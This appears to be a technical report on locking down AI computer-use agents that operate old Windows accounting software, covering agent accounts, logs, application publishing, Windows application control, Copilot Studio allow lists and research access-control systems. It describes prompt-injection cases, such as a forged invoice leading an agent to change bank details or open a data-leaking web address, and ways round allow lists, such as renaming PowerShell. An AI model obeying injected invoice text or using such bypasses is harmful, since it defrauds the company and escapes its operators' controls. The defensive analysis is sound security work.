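In November 2025, Microsoft promised in *Preparing for what's next* (2025) that administrators would be able to observe agent accounts with their usual event logs. Those logs can show that the agent signed in at 10:02 and started the accounting program at 10:03, but they normally won't show that it changed a supplier's bank details at 10:17, because that happened inside the program. To see that change, the company needs the program's own log.

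Some old programs take the user's identity from Windows, so their logs will name the agent automatically if it has its own Windows account. Others have their own logins. If the company buys only five logins and all five belong to people, somebody will be tempted to let the agent borrow one. The program will then record that person's name for the agent's work, even if the agent has its own Windows account and machine.

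The feature that lets a person take over a Cloud PC could cause the same problem. Microsoft suggests that a person can use it to enter credentials and then return control to the agent. This is harmless if the credentials belong to the agent, but if the clerk types her own password into the accounts program, everything the agent does next appears under her name, and the agent may keep her access until somebody signs out.

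An investigator could still compare the program's log with the Windows log. If the clerk was on holiday when the program recorded her name, and the Windows log shows an agent running the program then, the agent probably made the change. This doesn't work if the clerk and the agent were both working at the time, which a separate session allows. It is much better to give the agent its own login, a sixth, which will usually cost less than one disputed payment.

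The database log may also fail to distinguish the agent's actions from those of human users, even if the agent has its own Windows identity. In some client-server programs, every copy of the client connects to the database with the same technical account, and the program itself keeps track of who is using it. The database log then shows the same account name for everyone in the company.

The agent's name in a log shows which software changed a record, but not who requested the change. If six clerks share one invoice agent, the log should identify both the agent and the clerk who started the job.

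### When the agent receives the clerk's full role

Copying an existing user is often the quickest way to set up a new one, so an administrator in a hurry may copy the clerk's account, including its groups and its role in the accounts program. The agent then has its own account but can still use all 25 of the clerk's commands, although it needs only 4.

The forged invoice from the invented example still works with that role. If the agent has its own login in the accounts program, the company will find out sooner who made the change, but it may have paid the attacker by then.

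Supporters of separate accounts can fairly reply that the problem here is poor setup, not the idea itself. Microsoft's own principles for agents include least privilege, with permissions that are specific and limited in time. A separate account makes a narrower role practical. The clerk needs the right to change bank details, so the company couldn't remove it from the clerk's account, but it can leave that right out of the agent's role.

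Suppose the accounts program also has a role for temporary staff that allows the 4 commands the task needs and 5 harmless ones, such as viewing a list of drafts. With this role, the agent has 5 unnecessary commands instead of 21, and none of them changes bank details. When the forged invoice misleads the agent into trying to change those details, the server refuses. If the program logs refusals, the company also has a warning that something was wrong with the invoice.

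This works only if the server checks the role, since code the agent writes might get past a greyed-out button. The company should test the role by trying the forbidden action with a dummy supplier, and should keep the agent from running code unless the job requires it.

Some programs have only two roles, user and administrator. If each person connects to the database under their own account, the company may still be able to deny the agent's account permission to change the column that holds bank details. This isn't possible if everyone connects through one technical account. The company should test the restriction on a copy of the database first, because the old program's developers never expected such a refusal, and the program might show an unhelpful error or crash.

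A narrow role can still be too broad for some of the people who use the agent. A trainee who can't view the supplier list could get it by asking an agent that can, which would make the agent a confused deputy. Under Microsoft's principles, an agent mustn't have more access than the person who started the task. An agent with one fixed account and several users will break that rule unless it has no more access than its least privileged user, or its software checks each person's rights before accepting a task.

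## The case for exposing one application instead of a desktop

The company could give the agent only the accounts program, since entering invoices doesn't require the other programs that come with even a dedicated machine. A remote machine could send the agent that program's window without a desktop, Windows could block other programs from starting, or the agent's software could block clicks in them.

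### One program is often enough

Many of the jobs that companies give these agents take place in one or two programs, and entering data into an old system rarely requires a whole desktop. AWS's pharmacy demonstration used only one program. Microsoft promotes the example of Graebel, an employee relocation company whose platform, Global Connect, lacked API support. Graebel's agent interprets emailed requests, checks them against business rules and operates Global Connect through its screens. Microsoft reports less manual work and faster turnaround but gives no figures. Vendors tend to choose simple examples, though, and nobody seems to have counted how many programs a typical job needs.

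An agent that can't reach payroll can't misuse it, whether it is misled by a forged invoice or clicks in the wrong place. The company therefore doesn't have to predict what might go wrong there.

A list of permitted programs is also easy to write. Deciding that the agent needs accounts but not payroll takes a minute, and an auditor can check the restriction by trying to open payroll. A list of permitted commands would be harder to write, because the clerk's five applications may contain hundreds of commands, and only someone who knows each application could say which ones the agent needs.

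Exposing only one application will probably also make the agent more reliable. *Connect Your Windows PC to Your AI Agent*, a guide to Copilot Studio from the technology company Peakup, warns that unexpected alerts can interrupt the agent. If no email program is running, for example, an email notification can't cover the Save button.

### Publishing a single window

Application publishing delivers one program's window from a remote machine instead of a whole desktop. Microsoft calls its version RemoteApp. Citrix's published applications and AWS's application streaming work on the same principle.

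RemoteApp is part of Azure Virtual Desktop, Microsoft's service for running Windows desktops and programs in its cloud. An administrator creates an application group, adds the accounts program to it and assigns the agent's account to the group. Microsoft lets the administrator choose a program from the Start menu or by its file path, which helps if an old installer never created a shortcut. When the agent opens the program, this happens:

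1. The session host, which is the remote machine, signs in the agent's account and creates a session.
2. The host starts the accounts program in that session.
3. The host sends the program's windows to a client on the agent's machine, but not the desktop behind them.
4. The client sends the agent's clicks and keystrokes back to the host.

The host still runs an ordinary Windows session, with files, background programs and a network connection. The agent just doesn't see the desktop.

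Publishing a single application helps only if the agent's own machine contains little besides the client, or if the agent's software connects directly to the remote window. If the agent operates the clerk's PC and the accounts program appears there as a published window, the agent can still see and click on payroll next to it.

Publishing makes most sense for a company that already delivers the accounts program to its staff this way, because the agent can use the existing installation. It adds much less if the agent already has a dedicated machine with only the accounts program on it.

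### What the host can still start

Microsoft tells administrators that RemoteApp "isn't a security feature" and doesn't prevent other applications from starting. *Office, and potentially other apps, can launch other apps ... like a browser* (Espino, 2020) describes this happening in ordinary use to an administrator who had published Microsoft Office but not the Edge browser. When he clicked a link to see his account, Office started Edge on the host, and Edge appeared as another remote window.

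Another administrator in the same discussion complained that Teams, Microsoft's chat program, appeared whenever he started a published application. Neither administrator was trying to get outside the published application. An agent could open a browser in the same way by clicking a help link, and an instruction written on an invoice could lead it to do so.

That browser could probably open any website. Microsoft says session hosts can connect to anything on the internet by default, and recommends a firewall or proxy for companies that want to limit this.

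Session hosts often serve several people at once, so the host that runs the accounts program may also have payroll software installed for someone else. The company should give the agent a separate group of hosts with only the programs it needs. It also shouldn't give the agent administrator rights on a shared host, because Microsoft says users with those rights can cross the boundaries between sessions.

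### Clipboard, drives and printers

People often need to move material between a published program and their own PC. Remote desktop products therefore offer redirection, which connects parts of the user's machine to the remote session. Redirection can undo much of the benefit of publishing one window:

- Clipboard redirection lets the agent copy the supplier list out of the accounts program and paste it into something on its own machine.
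- Drive redirection makes the disks of the client's machine appear in the remote program's file dialogs. If that machine is the clerk's PC, the agent could attach a private file to an invoice.
- Printer redirection sends pages to the client's printers, and some of these save a document as a file instead of printing it.
- USB redirection can give the remote session access to a memory stick.

Microsoft says all four are off by default in Azure Virtual Desktop but still advises administrators to review them. It also lets administrators restrict the clipboard to one direction or to certain types of content, such as text but not files. Citrix and AWS have their own settings, so a company can't assume the same defaults there.

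The invoice desk can leave all four off, because the agent types what it reads and the host can open the folder of scans directly on the company's server.

Some security settings designed for people will interfere with the agent. Microsoft recommends locking idle sessions, but Peakup says the machine mustn't lock its screen while a Copilot Studio agent is running. If an administrator copies the staff's settings to the agent's host, the screen lock may stop the agent. Turning off the lock on that host is reasonable if the host is in a data centre, where nobody walks past the screen.

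### Letting Windows decide what may start

Microsoft recommends the Windows features App Control or AppLocker to ensure that only approved applications run on a session host. Both also work on ordinary PCs. Windows checks a program's file against the company's rules before running it, so the rules apply whether the agent clicks an icon or the accounts program tries to open a browser.

Windows can recognise a program in several ways. The main types of rule have different weaknesses with old software:

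| Type of rule | What Windows checks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Where the file is | Another program in the same place can also run |
| Hash | A fingerprint calculated from the file's contents | Every update needs a new rule |
| Publisher | The developer's digital signature | Many old programs don't have one |

Administrators usually find hash rules tedious because modern programs change every few weeks, but a hash rule suits a legacy application that nobody has updated since 2009. A path rule is riskier because some old programs save data in their own folder. Users therefore have permission to write there, and an agent with the same permission could save another program in that folder and run it.

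The company has to write these rules carefully, because AppLocker's default rules let everyone run anything in the Windows and Program Files folders, which normally include PowerShell, the browser and probably payroll. The rules also have to allow any helper programs that the accounts program starts, such as one that prints reports. Both features have an audit mode that records what Windows would have blocked. The company should leave audit mode on through at least one month-end, when people use parts of the program they don't use at other times.

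An App Control policy applies to the whole machine, so on a PC that the clerk and the agent share, it can't block payroll for the agent while allowing it for the clerk. AppLocker rules can apply to particular users, so they can do this if the agent has its own account, but not if it works under the clerk's account.

Application control also doesn't restrict what a program does after it starts, so macros and file dialogs still work as before.

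### Copilot Studio's allow list

The agent's software can also restrict the agent to a list of programs. Microsoft has documented such a list in detail for Copilot Studio, where the person who builds an agent is called its maker. The maker writes the instructions, chooses the machine and decides which programs the agent may operate.

By default, the agent may operate any website or application. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* (March 2026 version) explains how to restrict this. The maker turns on access control, then enters the address of each permitted website and the product name or process name of each permitted desktop program, such as Microsoft Edge or msedge. Both names appear in Task Manager, the Windows tool that lists running programs.

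The agent's software enforces the list, as it does the application prompts in Codex and Claude. According to that version of the documentation, the list prevented the agent from acting in other programs and on other websites, but not from opening them. In Microsoft's example, the list contains only Edge and microsoft.com. The agent can open Bing from Edge's search bar, but any attempt to interact with Bing fails.

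An agent can do harm just by opening a web page or a program. A web address can contain data, so if a forged invoice got the agent to open an address containing a supplier's account number, the attacker's server would receive the number as soon as the browser requested the page. The page could also contain further instructions, which the model would read in its next screenshot. The agent might also open the payroll program and see salaries on the first screen, even though it couldn't click on them.

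Computer use left preview on 13 May 2026, as Lazrek announced in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available* (2026). It isn't clear whether the list has become stricter since then. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, still reported the gap on 22 May but may have relied on preview documentation.

Microsoft makes a stronger claim for the standalone version of the tool, which several agents can reuse and which entered preview in May. *Add standalone computer use tools to agents and agent flows (preview)* calls the list a "hard restriction" that prevents the agent from navigating to unauthorised websites or applications. This may be a real change or a loose description of the same check. A company can find out in a few minutes by putting only the accounts program on the list and telling the agent to open Notepad. Until it has, it should assume that the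 agent can open other programs.

When a maker adds the standalone tool to an agent, the agent gets an independent copy. If the company later removes a program from the original's list, it also has to remove it from every copy. By contrast, the automated workflows that Microsoft calls agent flows always use the latest published version of the tool.

### A name is weak evidence

The list's protection depends on how it identifies programs. Peakup reproduces error messages in which Copilot Studio refuses to use "chrome" and "msedgewebview2", both of which are process names. A process normally takes its name from the program's file, so anyone who can copy PowerShell could rename the copy accounts.exe and match a list entry for "accounts". The product name isn't much more reliable, because it is descriptive text that a developer puts in the file. Microsoft's instructions for the list don't mention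 checking a digital signature or the file's location.

An agent would need several steps to exploit this, and few attackers would bother while simpler methods work. A more likely problem is that different programs can share a process name. Programs written in Java often run as javaw, and databases built in Microsoft Access all run as Microsoft Access. If a company built both its accounts and payroll programs in Access, it couldn't use a list of process names to allow one and refuse the other.

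The msedgewebview2 message points to a similar problem. Msedgewebview2 is the process name of WebView2, a Microsoft component that displays web pages inside desktop programs. If the accounts program shows its help pages this way, the maker may have to add the component to the list. The agent could then probably use it in other programs too.

Process names are even less useful for telling applications apart when the applications are published from a server. The agent uses the accounting application through a remote client, so the process running on the agent's machine is the client. If the company publishes the accounting and payroll applications to the same user account, the agent's software gets the client's name for both. The administrator has to separate them on the server by assigning only the accounting application to the agent.

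A hash or publisher rule in Windows blocks PowerShell even if the file has been renamed, because renaming it doesn't change its contents or signature. Such a rule doesn't protect the Access databases, because Windows would check only Access itself, which the company has allowed. The company would need file permissions to keep the agent out of the payroll database.

### Whose credentials the agent uses

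Even when an agent can reach only one program, what it can do there depends on its credentials. A Copilot Studio agent can have two sets, one for signing in to the Windows machine and one for signing in to the program.

The maker can store a username and password for the program, and the tool enters them when a sign-in prompt appears. This is safer than writing the password into the agent's instructions. Microsoft encrypts stored passwords in its own service or retrieves them from Azure Key Vault, its product for storing secrets. Stored credentials work with most types of Windows program, but Microsoft says that Java programs, command-line tools and Citrix might not be supported. Those are common ways to run old software, so the company should test whether stored credentials work with its program before choosing the product.

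The maker links each stored password to a program by its product or process name, so the tool might enter the real password if a fake program with the same name showed a sign-in prompt.

On the Windows machine, the agent uses its maker's credentials by default. Microsoft warns that if the maker shares such an agent, anyone who uses it can act with the maker's access on that machine. Suppose the accounts manager builds the invoice agent under her own account and shares it with a trainee. If the accounts program takes the user's identity from Windows, the trainee might be able to get the agent to approve a payment. The allow list wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would never leave the accounts program.

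Alternatively, the agent can use the credentials of whoever is running it, who then needs their own access to the machine. An administrator can require this for every agent in an environment, Copilot Studio's unit for grouping agents and settings. Itelio, an IT company that reposted Microsoft's notice, gives 25 August 2026 as the release date for this control and says it is off by default. Microsoft warns that turning it on affects existing agents immediately, and that agents running on a schedule or in the background will fail because nobody is there to sign in.

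That is a serious drawback, since Microsoft also says that computer use works best for agents that run in the background. A company that wants invoices entered overnight can't rely on a person's sign-in. It should give the agent a separate Windows account with only the access needed for invoices, and the maker should supply that account's credentials instead of her own. Anyone who shares the agent would then share only that access.

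### Jobs that need several programs

An agent that enters invoices also needs a program to open the scans. If they are PDF files, Windows opens them in Edge by default, so the list of allowed programs may include a web browser. The company can avoid this by installing a simple PDF viewer and making it the default.

Copilot Studio also lets the maker keep the scans off the agent's screen by defining inputs, which are values that change with each run. A separate step could extract the supplier, date and amount from the scan and pass them as inputs to computer use, which would then need only the accounts program. This also makes it harder for an attacker to pass the agent a hidden instruction, especially through a field that accepts only a date. A free-text description could still contain a misleading line.

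Some jobs need more than one application. At the end of the month, a clerk might export figures from the accounting program, rearrange them in a spreadsheet and email the result to a manager. An agent that did all of this would need three programs, including a spreadsheet that can run macros and an email program that can send the company's data anywhere. Limiting the agent to a list of allowed programs would then lose most of its benefit. It would be safer to divide the job between two agents with separate user accounts, so that the one that reads suppliers' invoices can't send email.

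The company also has to check the agent's other tools. In one of Microsoft's examples, a Copilot Studio agent takes client information from the screen and sends it with a separate email tool. The allow list for computer use covers programs and websites on the screen, so removing Outlook from the list wouldn't remove the email tool.

### Combining the controls

Each method leaves gaps, but other controls can close most of them:

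| What could still happen | Which method allows it | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts program opens a browser on the host | Publishing | Application control on the host |
| The agent attaches a file from the client's machine | Publishing with drive redirection | Turning off drive redirection |
| A renamed program passes as accounts | Allow list by name | A hash or publisher rule in Windows |
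| Opening a web address sends data to an attacker | Allow list that doesn't block opening | A firewall that permits only the necessary servers |
| The agent operates a program that Windows has to allow | Application control | Allow list in the agent's software |
| The agent opens other files through a file dialog | All three | File permissions for the agent's account |
| The agent changes a supplier's bank details | All three | Limits inside the accounts program |

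The fifth row applies to a company that runs Copilot Studio on its own machine. The company has to install Power Automate for desktop, a Microsoft product for automating other programs. Windows must allow Power Automate to run, but the agent has no reason to click in it. An allow list in the agent's software can keep the agent out of Power Automate while it runs, which application control can't do. This is a good reason to use both, even though application control is harder to bypass.

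The choice of machine determines which of these controls are available. Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* describes a hosted browser that needs no setup, but the customer can't manage it with Intune or install desktop programs on it. The accounts program therefore needs the company's own machine or a Cloud PC, where an administrator can add Windows rules. Microsoft's training slides from April 2026 present these machine controls and the allow list as separate safeguards, and a company shouldn't substitute one for the other.

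For the invoice desk, the cheapest sensible setup is a dedicated machine with the accounts program and a PDF viewer, a user account with little access, application control, and a firewall that permits only the necessary servers. Adding the allow list then takes a few more minutes. Before the agent handles real invoices, someone should tell it to open payroll, follow a help link and save a file outside the scans folder, and see which attempts fail.

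If the agent can reach only one application, a forged invoice couldn't get it to read the clerk's email or copy staff records from payroll, but could still lead to a change of bank details.

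## The case for permissions on each action in a task

An agent that can reach only the accounts program can still change a supplier's bank details there. A narrower role would prevent this, but many old programs have only one role for a clerk's whole job. A separate check outside the program can instead apply to each action, so that the agent can save a draft invoice but is blocked from changing bank details, even when the clerk's role allows both.

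To work, a permission has to name the action, the record and the purpose. The action alone is too broad, because "edit supplier" covers both correcting a postcode and redirecting every future payment. Naming the record limits the agent to the supplier whose invoice it is entering. The purpose matters because the same change can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. The agent should update a supplier's bank account if the clerk has phoned the supplier and then asks for the change, but not if the request comes from a line on an invoice. The accounts program can't distinguish these cases, which makes the agent a confused deputy, but a check that starts from the clerk's instruction can.

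*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes each action with ten fields, including the person or agent responsible, the operation, the recipient, the quantity and the purpose. It also checks combinations, so an agent with permission to read a confidential document and to send messages still needs a further permission to send that document to an outsider. A list of allowed programs can't express that rule.

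### CSAgent: conditions that depend on the user's intent

CSAgent is a prototype from Zhejiang University. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, treat everything an agent can do in an application as a function, whether it is an API call, a typed command or a press of one button. Harmless functions need no conditions, and dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, need the user's explicit consent. For the functions in between, the developer lists the reasons a user might have, called intents, and sets conditions for each. One of the paper's examples is deleting a file:

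| Intent | Conditions for deleting the file |
|---|---|
| Clear out temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user named the file, and it isn't critical to the system |
| Tidy up a collection of files | The files are duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

An agent that has to clear out temporary files therefore can't delete last year's accounts, although both actions are deletions. When the agent works through a graphical interface, the check goes like this:

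1. The user's instruction goes to the agent and, at the same time, to a separate language model. This second model selects the matching intents from the prepared list and extracts details such as a recipient's name.
2. The agent chooses a position to click. CSAgent looks up that position in the interface's tree of elements, finds the control there, and uses the control's identifiers to find the function.
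3. CSAgent retrieves the conditions for that function and intent and compares them with current facts, such as the file's location.
4. If all the conditions hold, the click goes ahead. If not, CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent which condition failed, so that the agent can try another way.

Gong and colleagues argue that prompt injection can't change the check's result because the check uses only trusted sources, such as the user's instruction and the operating system. Text injected into an invoice might cause the agent to attempt a deletion, but the check doesn't use the invoice to determine what the user intended.

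Developers can write the conditions themselves or have a language model draft them. For a graphical program, the model reads the source code and finds the event handlers, the code that runs when someone uses a control. Another tool traces what each handler does. The model then predicts why a user might want each function and proposes conditions, which a developer can review.

The policy is fixed before anyone uses the agent, because models write rules inconsistently. When the researchers had a model draft policies for the same functions several times, the drafts scored only about 0.76 for similarity, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. A fixed policy is the same on every machine, so a developer who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone.

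A separate operating system service enforces the permissions, but the agent's own software has to call it before each action, and the researchers assume that it does. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about such assumptions. In all four of the popular agents it examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed outside input. On Windows, an agent that could run its own code in the accounts program's session might send a click without calling the service. The company would have to make the service the only way to send input to that program.

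### CSAgent's test results

The researchers tested CSAgent on three existing sets of tasks and compared it with a system in which a model writes and checks rules while the agent works. The table shows how often a simulated attack succeeded.

| Test | How the agent acts | No protection | Rules written during the task | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | API calls | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
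| AgentBench | Typed commands | – | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld | Screen of an Android phone | – | 5.09% | 1.21% |

The paper's figure of 99.36% for attacks blocked by CSAgent is a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to the best result. The ordinary average of the three results is 98.9%, which is still very good.

AndroidWorld is the closest of the three to an agent in an old Windows program, but its attacks were artificial. Each test paired a user's request with an action that didn't fit it and recorded whether CSAgent refused. This shows that the rules catch actions unrelated to the request, but not how well they would work against an attacker who had studied them and looked for a harmful action that fitted the request.

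The agent also finished less work with this protection. On AgentDojo, the share of legitimate tasks completed during attacks fell from 53.75% to 35.48%. In the part that simulates Slack, a workplace chat program, it fell from 64.76% to 18.10%. Gong and colleagues explain that many of these tasks depend on emails and web pages, which they had marked as untrusted, so CSAgent stopped to ask the user. The tests ended a task at the first refusal, but in real use a person could approve the action and let the agent continue.

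That is a fair reply for an office assistant who sometimes needs a web page, but it doesn't help the invoice desk much, because every amount and date the agent enters there comes from a supplier's document. If the clerk had to confirm each one, the constant approval prompts would return.

CSAgent added less than 5% to the running time on AgentBench and AndroidWorld, but 48.46% on AgentDojo. The paper's reported average of 6.83% can't be a simple average of the three, which would be at least 16%.

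### Letting an invoice supply a value but not an instruction

The invoice desk needs a rule that lets the agent copy an amount from an invoice but doesn't let the invoice's text determine where the amount goes. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) built a system that separates the value from its destination. Before the model sees any untrusted text, it has to write a short program for its next action. The program might be "type the customer's review into the Description field", with a blank for the review. An isolated model then reads the review and fills in the blank. If the review contains an instruction to use the Title field instead, that instruction ends up in the Description field as ordinary text.

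The researchers ran the system on 400 web tasks with three current models, five times each. It completed 53.55% of the tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for an earlier design that planned the whole task in advance. These runs involved no attacks, so they measure only how much the protection reduces task completion. The researchers rely on a proof to show how strong the protection is.

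The proof assumes that the software can identify which parts of the screen to trust. On a shopping site, the page's code can separate the shop's own labels from customers' reviews. An old accounts program may show a supplier's note in the same kind of box as its own messages, so somebody would have to mark which text is which by hand.

### AC4A: permissions on records

CSAgent bases its rules on what a program can do, while *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) bases them on the things a program holds, called resources. Each permission in *AC4A* pairs a resource with an action.

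The application's developer arranges the resources in a tree. A calendar's tree might lead from years to months to days, and permission for a year covers every month in it. The developer also chooses the actions, which will usually be read, write and create. In AC4A's notation, permission to read the calendar for June 2026 looks like this:

`Year(2026)::Month(June), read`

The double colon leads down one level of the tree. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January), read` covers every January.

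If the invoice desk handled a supplier called Harlow Paper, the company might write the permission `Supplier(Harlow Paper)::Invoice(?), create`. It should avoid the shorter `Supplier(Harlow Paper), write`, which would cover everything below the supplier in the tree, probably including bank details.

The developer supplies two functions for checking requests. The permission function determines which permissions would be sufficient for the agent's request. The resource-difference function compares what the request needs with one permission the agent has, and returns whatever is still missing. AC4A repeats this comparison for each of the agent's permissions and allows the request only if nothing is missing at the end.

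Suppose an agent has permission to read January 2026 and requests all events from 1 January to 15 February. A permission function that works in whole months returns January and February. The difference function removes January, but February remains, so AC4A refuses the whole request. It also shows the user the missing permission so they can decide whether to grant it.

AC4A can't verify that the permission function is correct. If a developer's mistake made the function return only January, AC4A would allow the request and the agent would see February too.

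Some agents work in a web browser and make no API calls that AC4A could check. For these, a configuration file links parts of a web page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every listed part that the agent has no permission to use. In a demonstration with Microsoft's Outlook calendar, an agent with read permission for June could see that month, but the controls for creating an event stayed covered. On the travel site Expedia, the agent could search for flights but couldn't book Delta flight 1847 until the user granted permission to create that booking.

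Sharma and Grossman wrote the Outlook file without help from Microsoft, which suggests that a company could write one for an old program whose vendor no longer exists. A Windows version would need UI Automation or something similar to list the controls, and the company would also have to prevent the agent from reaching a covered button with the keyboard.

AC4A takes a riskier approach to unlisted parts of a page, which remain visible and need no permission. This makes sense for logos and headings, but if the person writing the file overlooks an Approve button, the agent can use it. For API calls, Sharma and Grossman suggest a safer rule, which is to require broad permissions for anything unlisted. Unlisted buttons in an accounts program need equally strict treatment.

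AC4A's evidence is a set of demonstrations in which the researchers deliberately triggered forbidden requests and confirmed that the system refused them. The demonstrations show that the mechanism can work with real websites, but they don't provide a rate of blocked attacks to compare with CSAgent's.

The AC4A paper also points out two limits that would matter in accounting. AC4A can't express a condition such as "purchases under $200" without defining those purchases as a separate resource, whereas CSAgent's conditions can compare numbers. AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them. A user who lets the agent change one event on a certain date also lets it delete the others on that date. Permissions that expire after one use would help, but AC4A doesn't have them yet.

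### TClone: recording what a person's work requires

A company could record what the agent needs instead of writing a list. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a system that makes quick copies of a running desktop, so that an agent can try something and discard the result if it fails.

TClone records which files, devices and system calls (requests to the operating system) an application uses while a person operates it. The recording becomes the application's profile, an allow list for agents that use the same application. When TClone makes a desktop copy for an agent, it applies the profiles of the applications in that copy. An agent with a web browser's profile couldn't read a folder of passwords that the browser never opened during the recording. The agent doesn't help make the profile, so an attacker can't use the agent to add permissions.

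Setting permissions for each action could greatly reduce what an agent can reach. The researchers found that the ordinary desktop offered more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. In tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, people and agents used about a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

But a profile of this kind can't distinguish one action from another inside a program. Saving a draft invoice and changing bank details probably use the same files, system calls and server connection. Even if the person being recorded only saved a draft, the profile would most likely also permit changing bank details. TClone is an easy way to find out which files an application needs, but a company would still need something like CSAgent or AC4A to control what the agent does with the supplier records.

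TClone enforces its profiles with two Linux features. Seccomp limits the system calls a program can make, and SELinux controls access to files, devices and network sockets based on their labels. A Windows version would need replacements for both, and a recorder. The recorder is the easy part, because Microsoft's Process Monitor already lists the files a program opens and the settings it reads from the registry, where many old programs keep their configuration.

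Enforcement would be harder because Windows has no general equivalent of seccomp that an administrator could apply to a twenty-year-old program. The company would have to rely on file and registry permissions, network rules and perhaps a container. File permissions normally apply to an account, not a program. If one agent account ran both the accounting program and a PDF viewer, each would also get the access the other needed.

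### Working out what a click means

CSAgent and AC4A both require a usable description of the agent's next action, which an agent that works from screenshots doesn't provide. Its output might be a left click 900 pixels across and 610 down. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls a click "weakly semantic" and notes that one can still confirm a destructive operation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a gap between the level at which people write policies and the level at which computers can enforce them.

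To close the gap on Windows, the checking software would have to put together three kinds of information:

- The control. UI Automation may report a button named "Save" at that position. As *Tactile* (2026) explains, it can also report the button's state, such as whether it is enabled.
- The window. The "New invoice" and "Supplier details" windows may both have a Save button, possibly in the same place.
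- The application's state. "Yes" could post a batch or cancel it, depending on the question in the dialog. The checker may also need to know which supplier's record is open and whether the invoice is still a draft.

Old programs often don't supply this information, because accessibility interfaces provide only what each application was written to expose, as *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) notes. If a program draws its own list of suppliers, the checker may be unable to determine whether the agent clicked on Harlow Paper or the supplier below it. Another model could read the name from the screenshot, but the permission would then depend on a model reading the screen, which the check was meant to avoid.

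The checker also has to recognise every other way of doing the same thing. A clerk can often save a record with a button, a menu item, a keyboard shortcut or the Enter key. Zhu and Wang require a complete list of these routes, and their system refuses any input it can't interpret clearly. Their method is sound if the list is complete. For an old program with poor documentation, somebody would have to find the routes by trying them.

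Even a correct interpretation can go out of date if a dialog appears just after the check. Zhu and Wang deal with this by issuing a ticket for one action by one route, so a ticket for a button can't be used for a typed command. Just before the action takes effect, their system recalculates what the action would do and checks whether anything has changed. An independent checker accepted all 3,464 recorded runs of this protocol, but those runs used a reference model with 60 registered routes, not a real desktop. The protocol also requires a receipt from the system that made the change, and an old accounts program is unlikely to issue one.

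The translation is necessary because the checker has to examine where each click will land. If it relied on the agent's explanation instead, it would approve a click that the agent described as saving a draft. Choudhary and colleagues show that this is unsafe even when the agent reports its intended action accurately. The agent chooses an action and locates its target in separate steps, and a misleading image can cause an error in the second. For example, the agent may select the Description field as its target but click on Title.

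Neither CSAgent nor AC4A has shown that this works in an old Windows program. CSAgent's graphical tests used open-source Android applications, so the researchers could match each control on the screen to the code behind it. AC4A used the structure of web pages. *ceLLMate* (2025) avoids the problem in browsers by checking the requests a page sends to its server, where a request to delete a message is recognisable. For the accounts program, the equivalent would be to check the traffic between its client and server. That traffic may be just as informative, but its format may be undocumented, and the company might need a specialist to decode it.

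### Who writes the rules?

CSAgent averaged about 150 policies for each of the Android applications. Writing that many by hand for a program that one department uses would be hard to justify. The tool that drafts them needs the program's source code, which the owner of an old program may never have had. Gong and colleagues admit that this requirement may hold back adoption.

The invoice desk needs far fewer rules because its agent uses only 4 commands. The company can write rules for those four and refuse everything else, without deciding what would make the other 36 safe. This will sometimes stop the agent when it has done nothing wrong, such as when a printer warning appears. A clerk can then deal with the warning and add it to the list of what is allowed.

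Sharma and Grossman consider the upkeep of configuration files to be AC4A's most significant practical limitation, because a redesigned web page can make a file useless. An old program is less likely to have this problem. If nobody has updated it since 2009, its Save button will probably have the same name next year. But its screens can still change without an update. It may show different menus after someone changes the agent's role, or a dialog that appears only when the financial year closes.

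A model could also label the controls while the agent works. *Prismata* (2026) does this for web pages, using a model to classify each element as inside or outside the scope of the user's task. The model receives only the element's text and its path through the page's structure, so hostile text elsewhere on the page can't influence the classification. UI Automation also arranges controls in a tree, so this approach might also work for Windows programs, but only those that give their controls meaningful names.

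Recording a person doing a task is easier than writing its permissions, but every recording leaves things out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that agents use tools that people don't, such as Python scripts, so permissions based on a person's recording may block an agent's legitimate work. They can also be too broad. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) reports an attempt to recover nine access rules from a log. In one run, a language model recovered eight exactly but missed the ninth because a broader rule fitted the same 54 permitted requests equally well. Similarly, if the clerk entered invoices only for British suppliers during the recording, the log would not show whether the agent should be allowed to enter them for foreign suppliers.

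*AgentGuardian* (2026) suggests a way to find some of these gaps. It used 60 normal runs of each application to create a policy and another 40 to measure how often the policy refused legitimate actions. The company could do the same with last month's invoices. It should also test some forbidden actions, because ordinary invoices can't reveal a rule that permits too much.

### When a language model drafts the policy

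Language models write valid access policies far more often than correct ones. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, had models translate written requirements into Cedar, a language for access policies. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.87% of 375 test cases, but its policy was fully correct in only 33.60%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar in every case, but its policy was fully correct in only 30.67%.

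One of their examples could come from the invoice desk. A finance manager can make payments only in business hours, and the invoice must be approved unless the manager is on the company's network. The requirement forbids payments at midnight, but a policy that puts the network exception in a separate rule, as seems natural, would allow them from the company's network. Few people would notice this error by reading the policy.

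*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found similar errors in another policy language. When a model wrote each policy in a single attempt, 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something were wrong. The model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one, and it turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. In an accounts program, that last error would turn "the supplier on this invoice" into any supplier.

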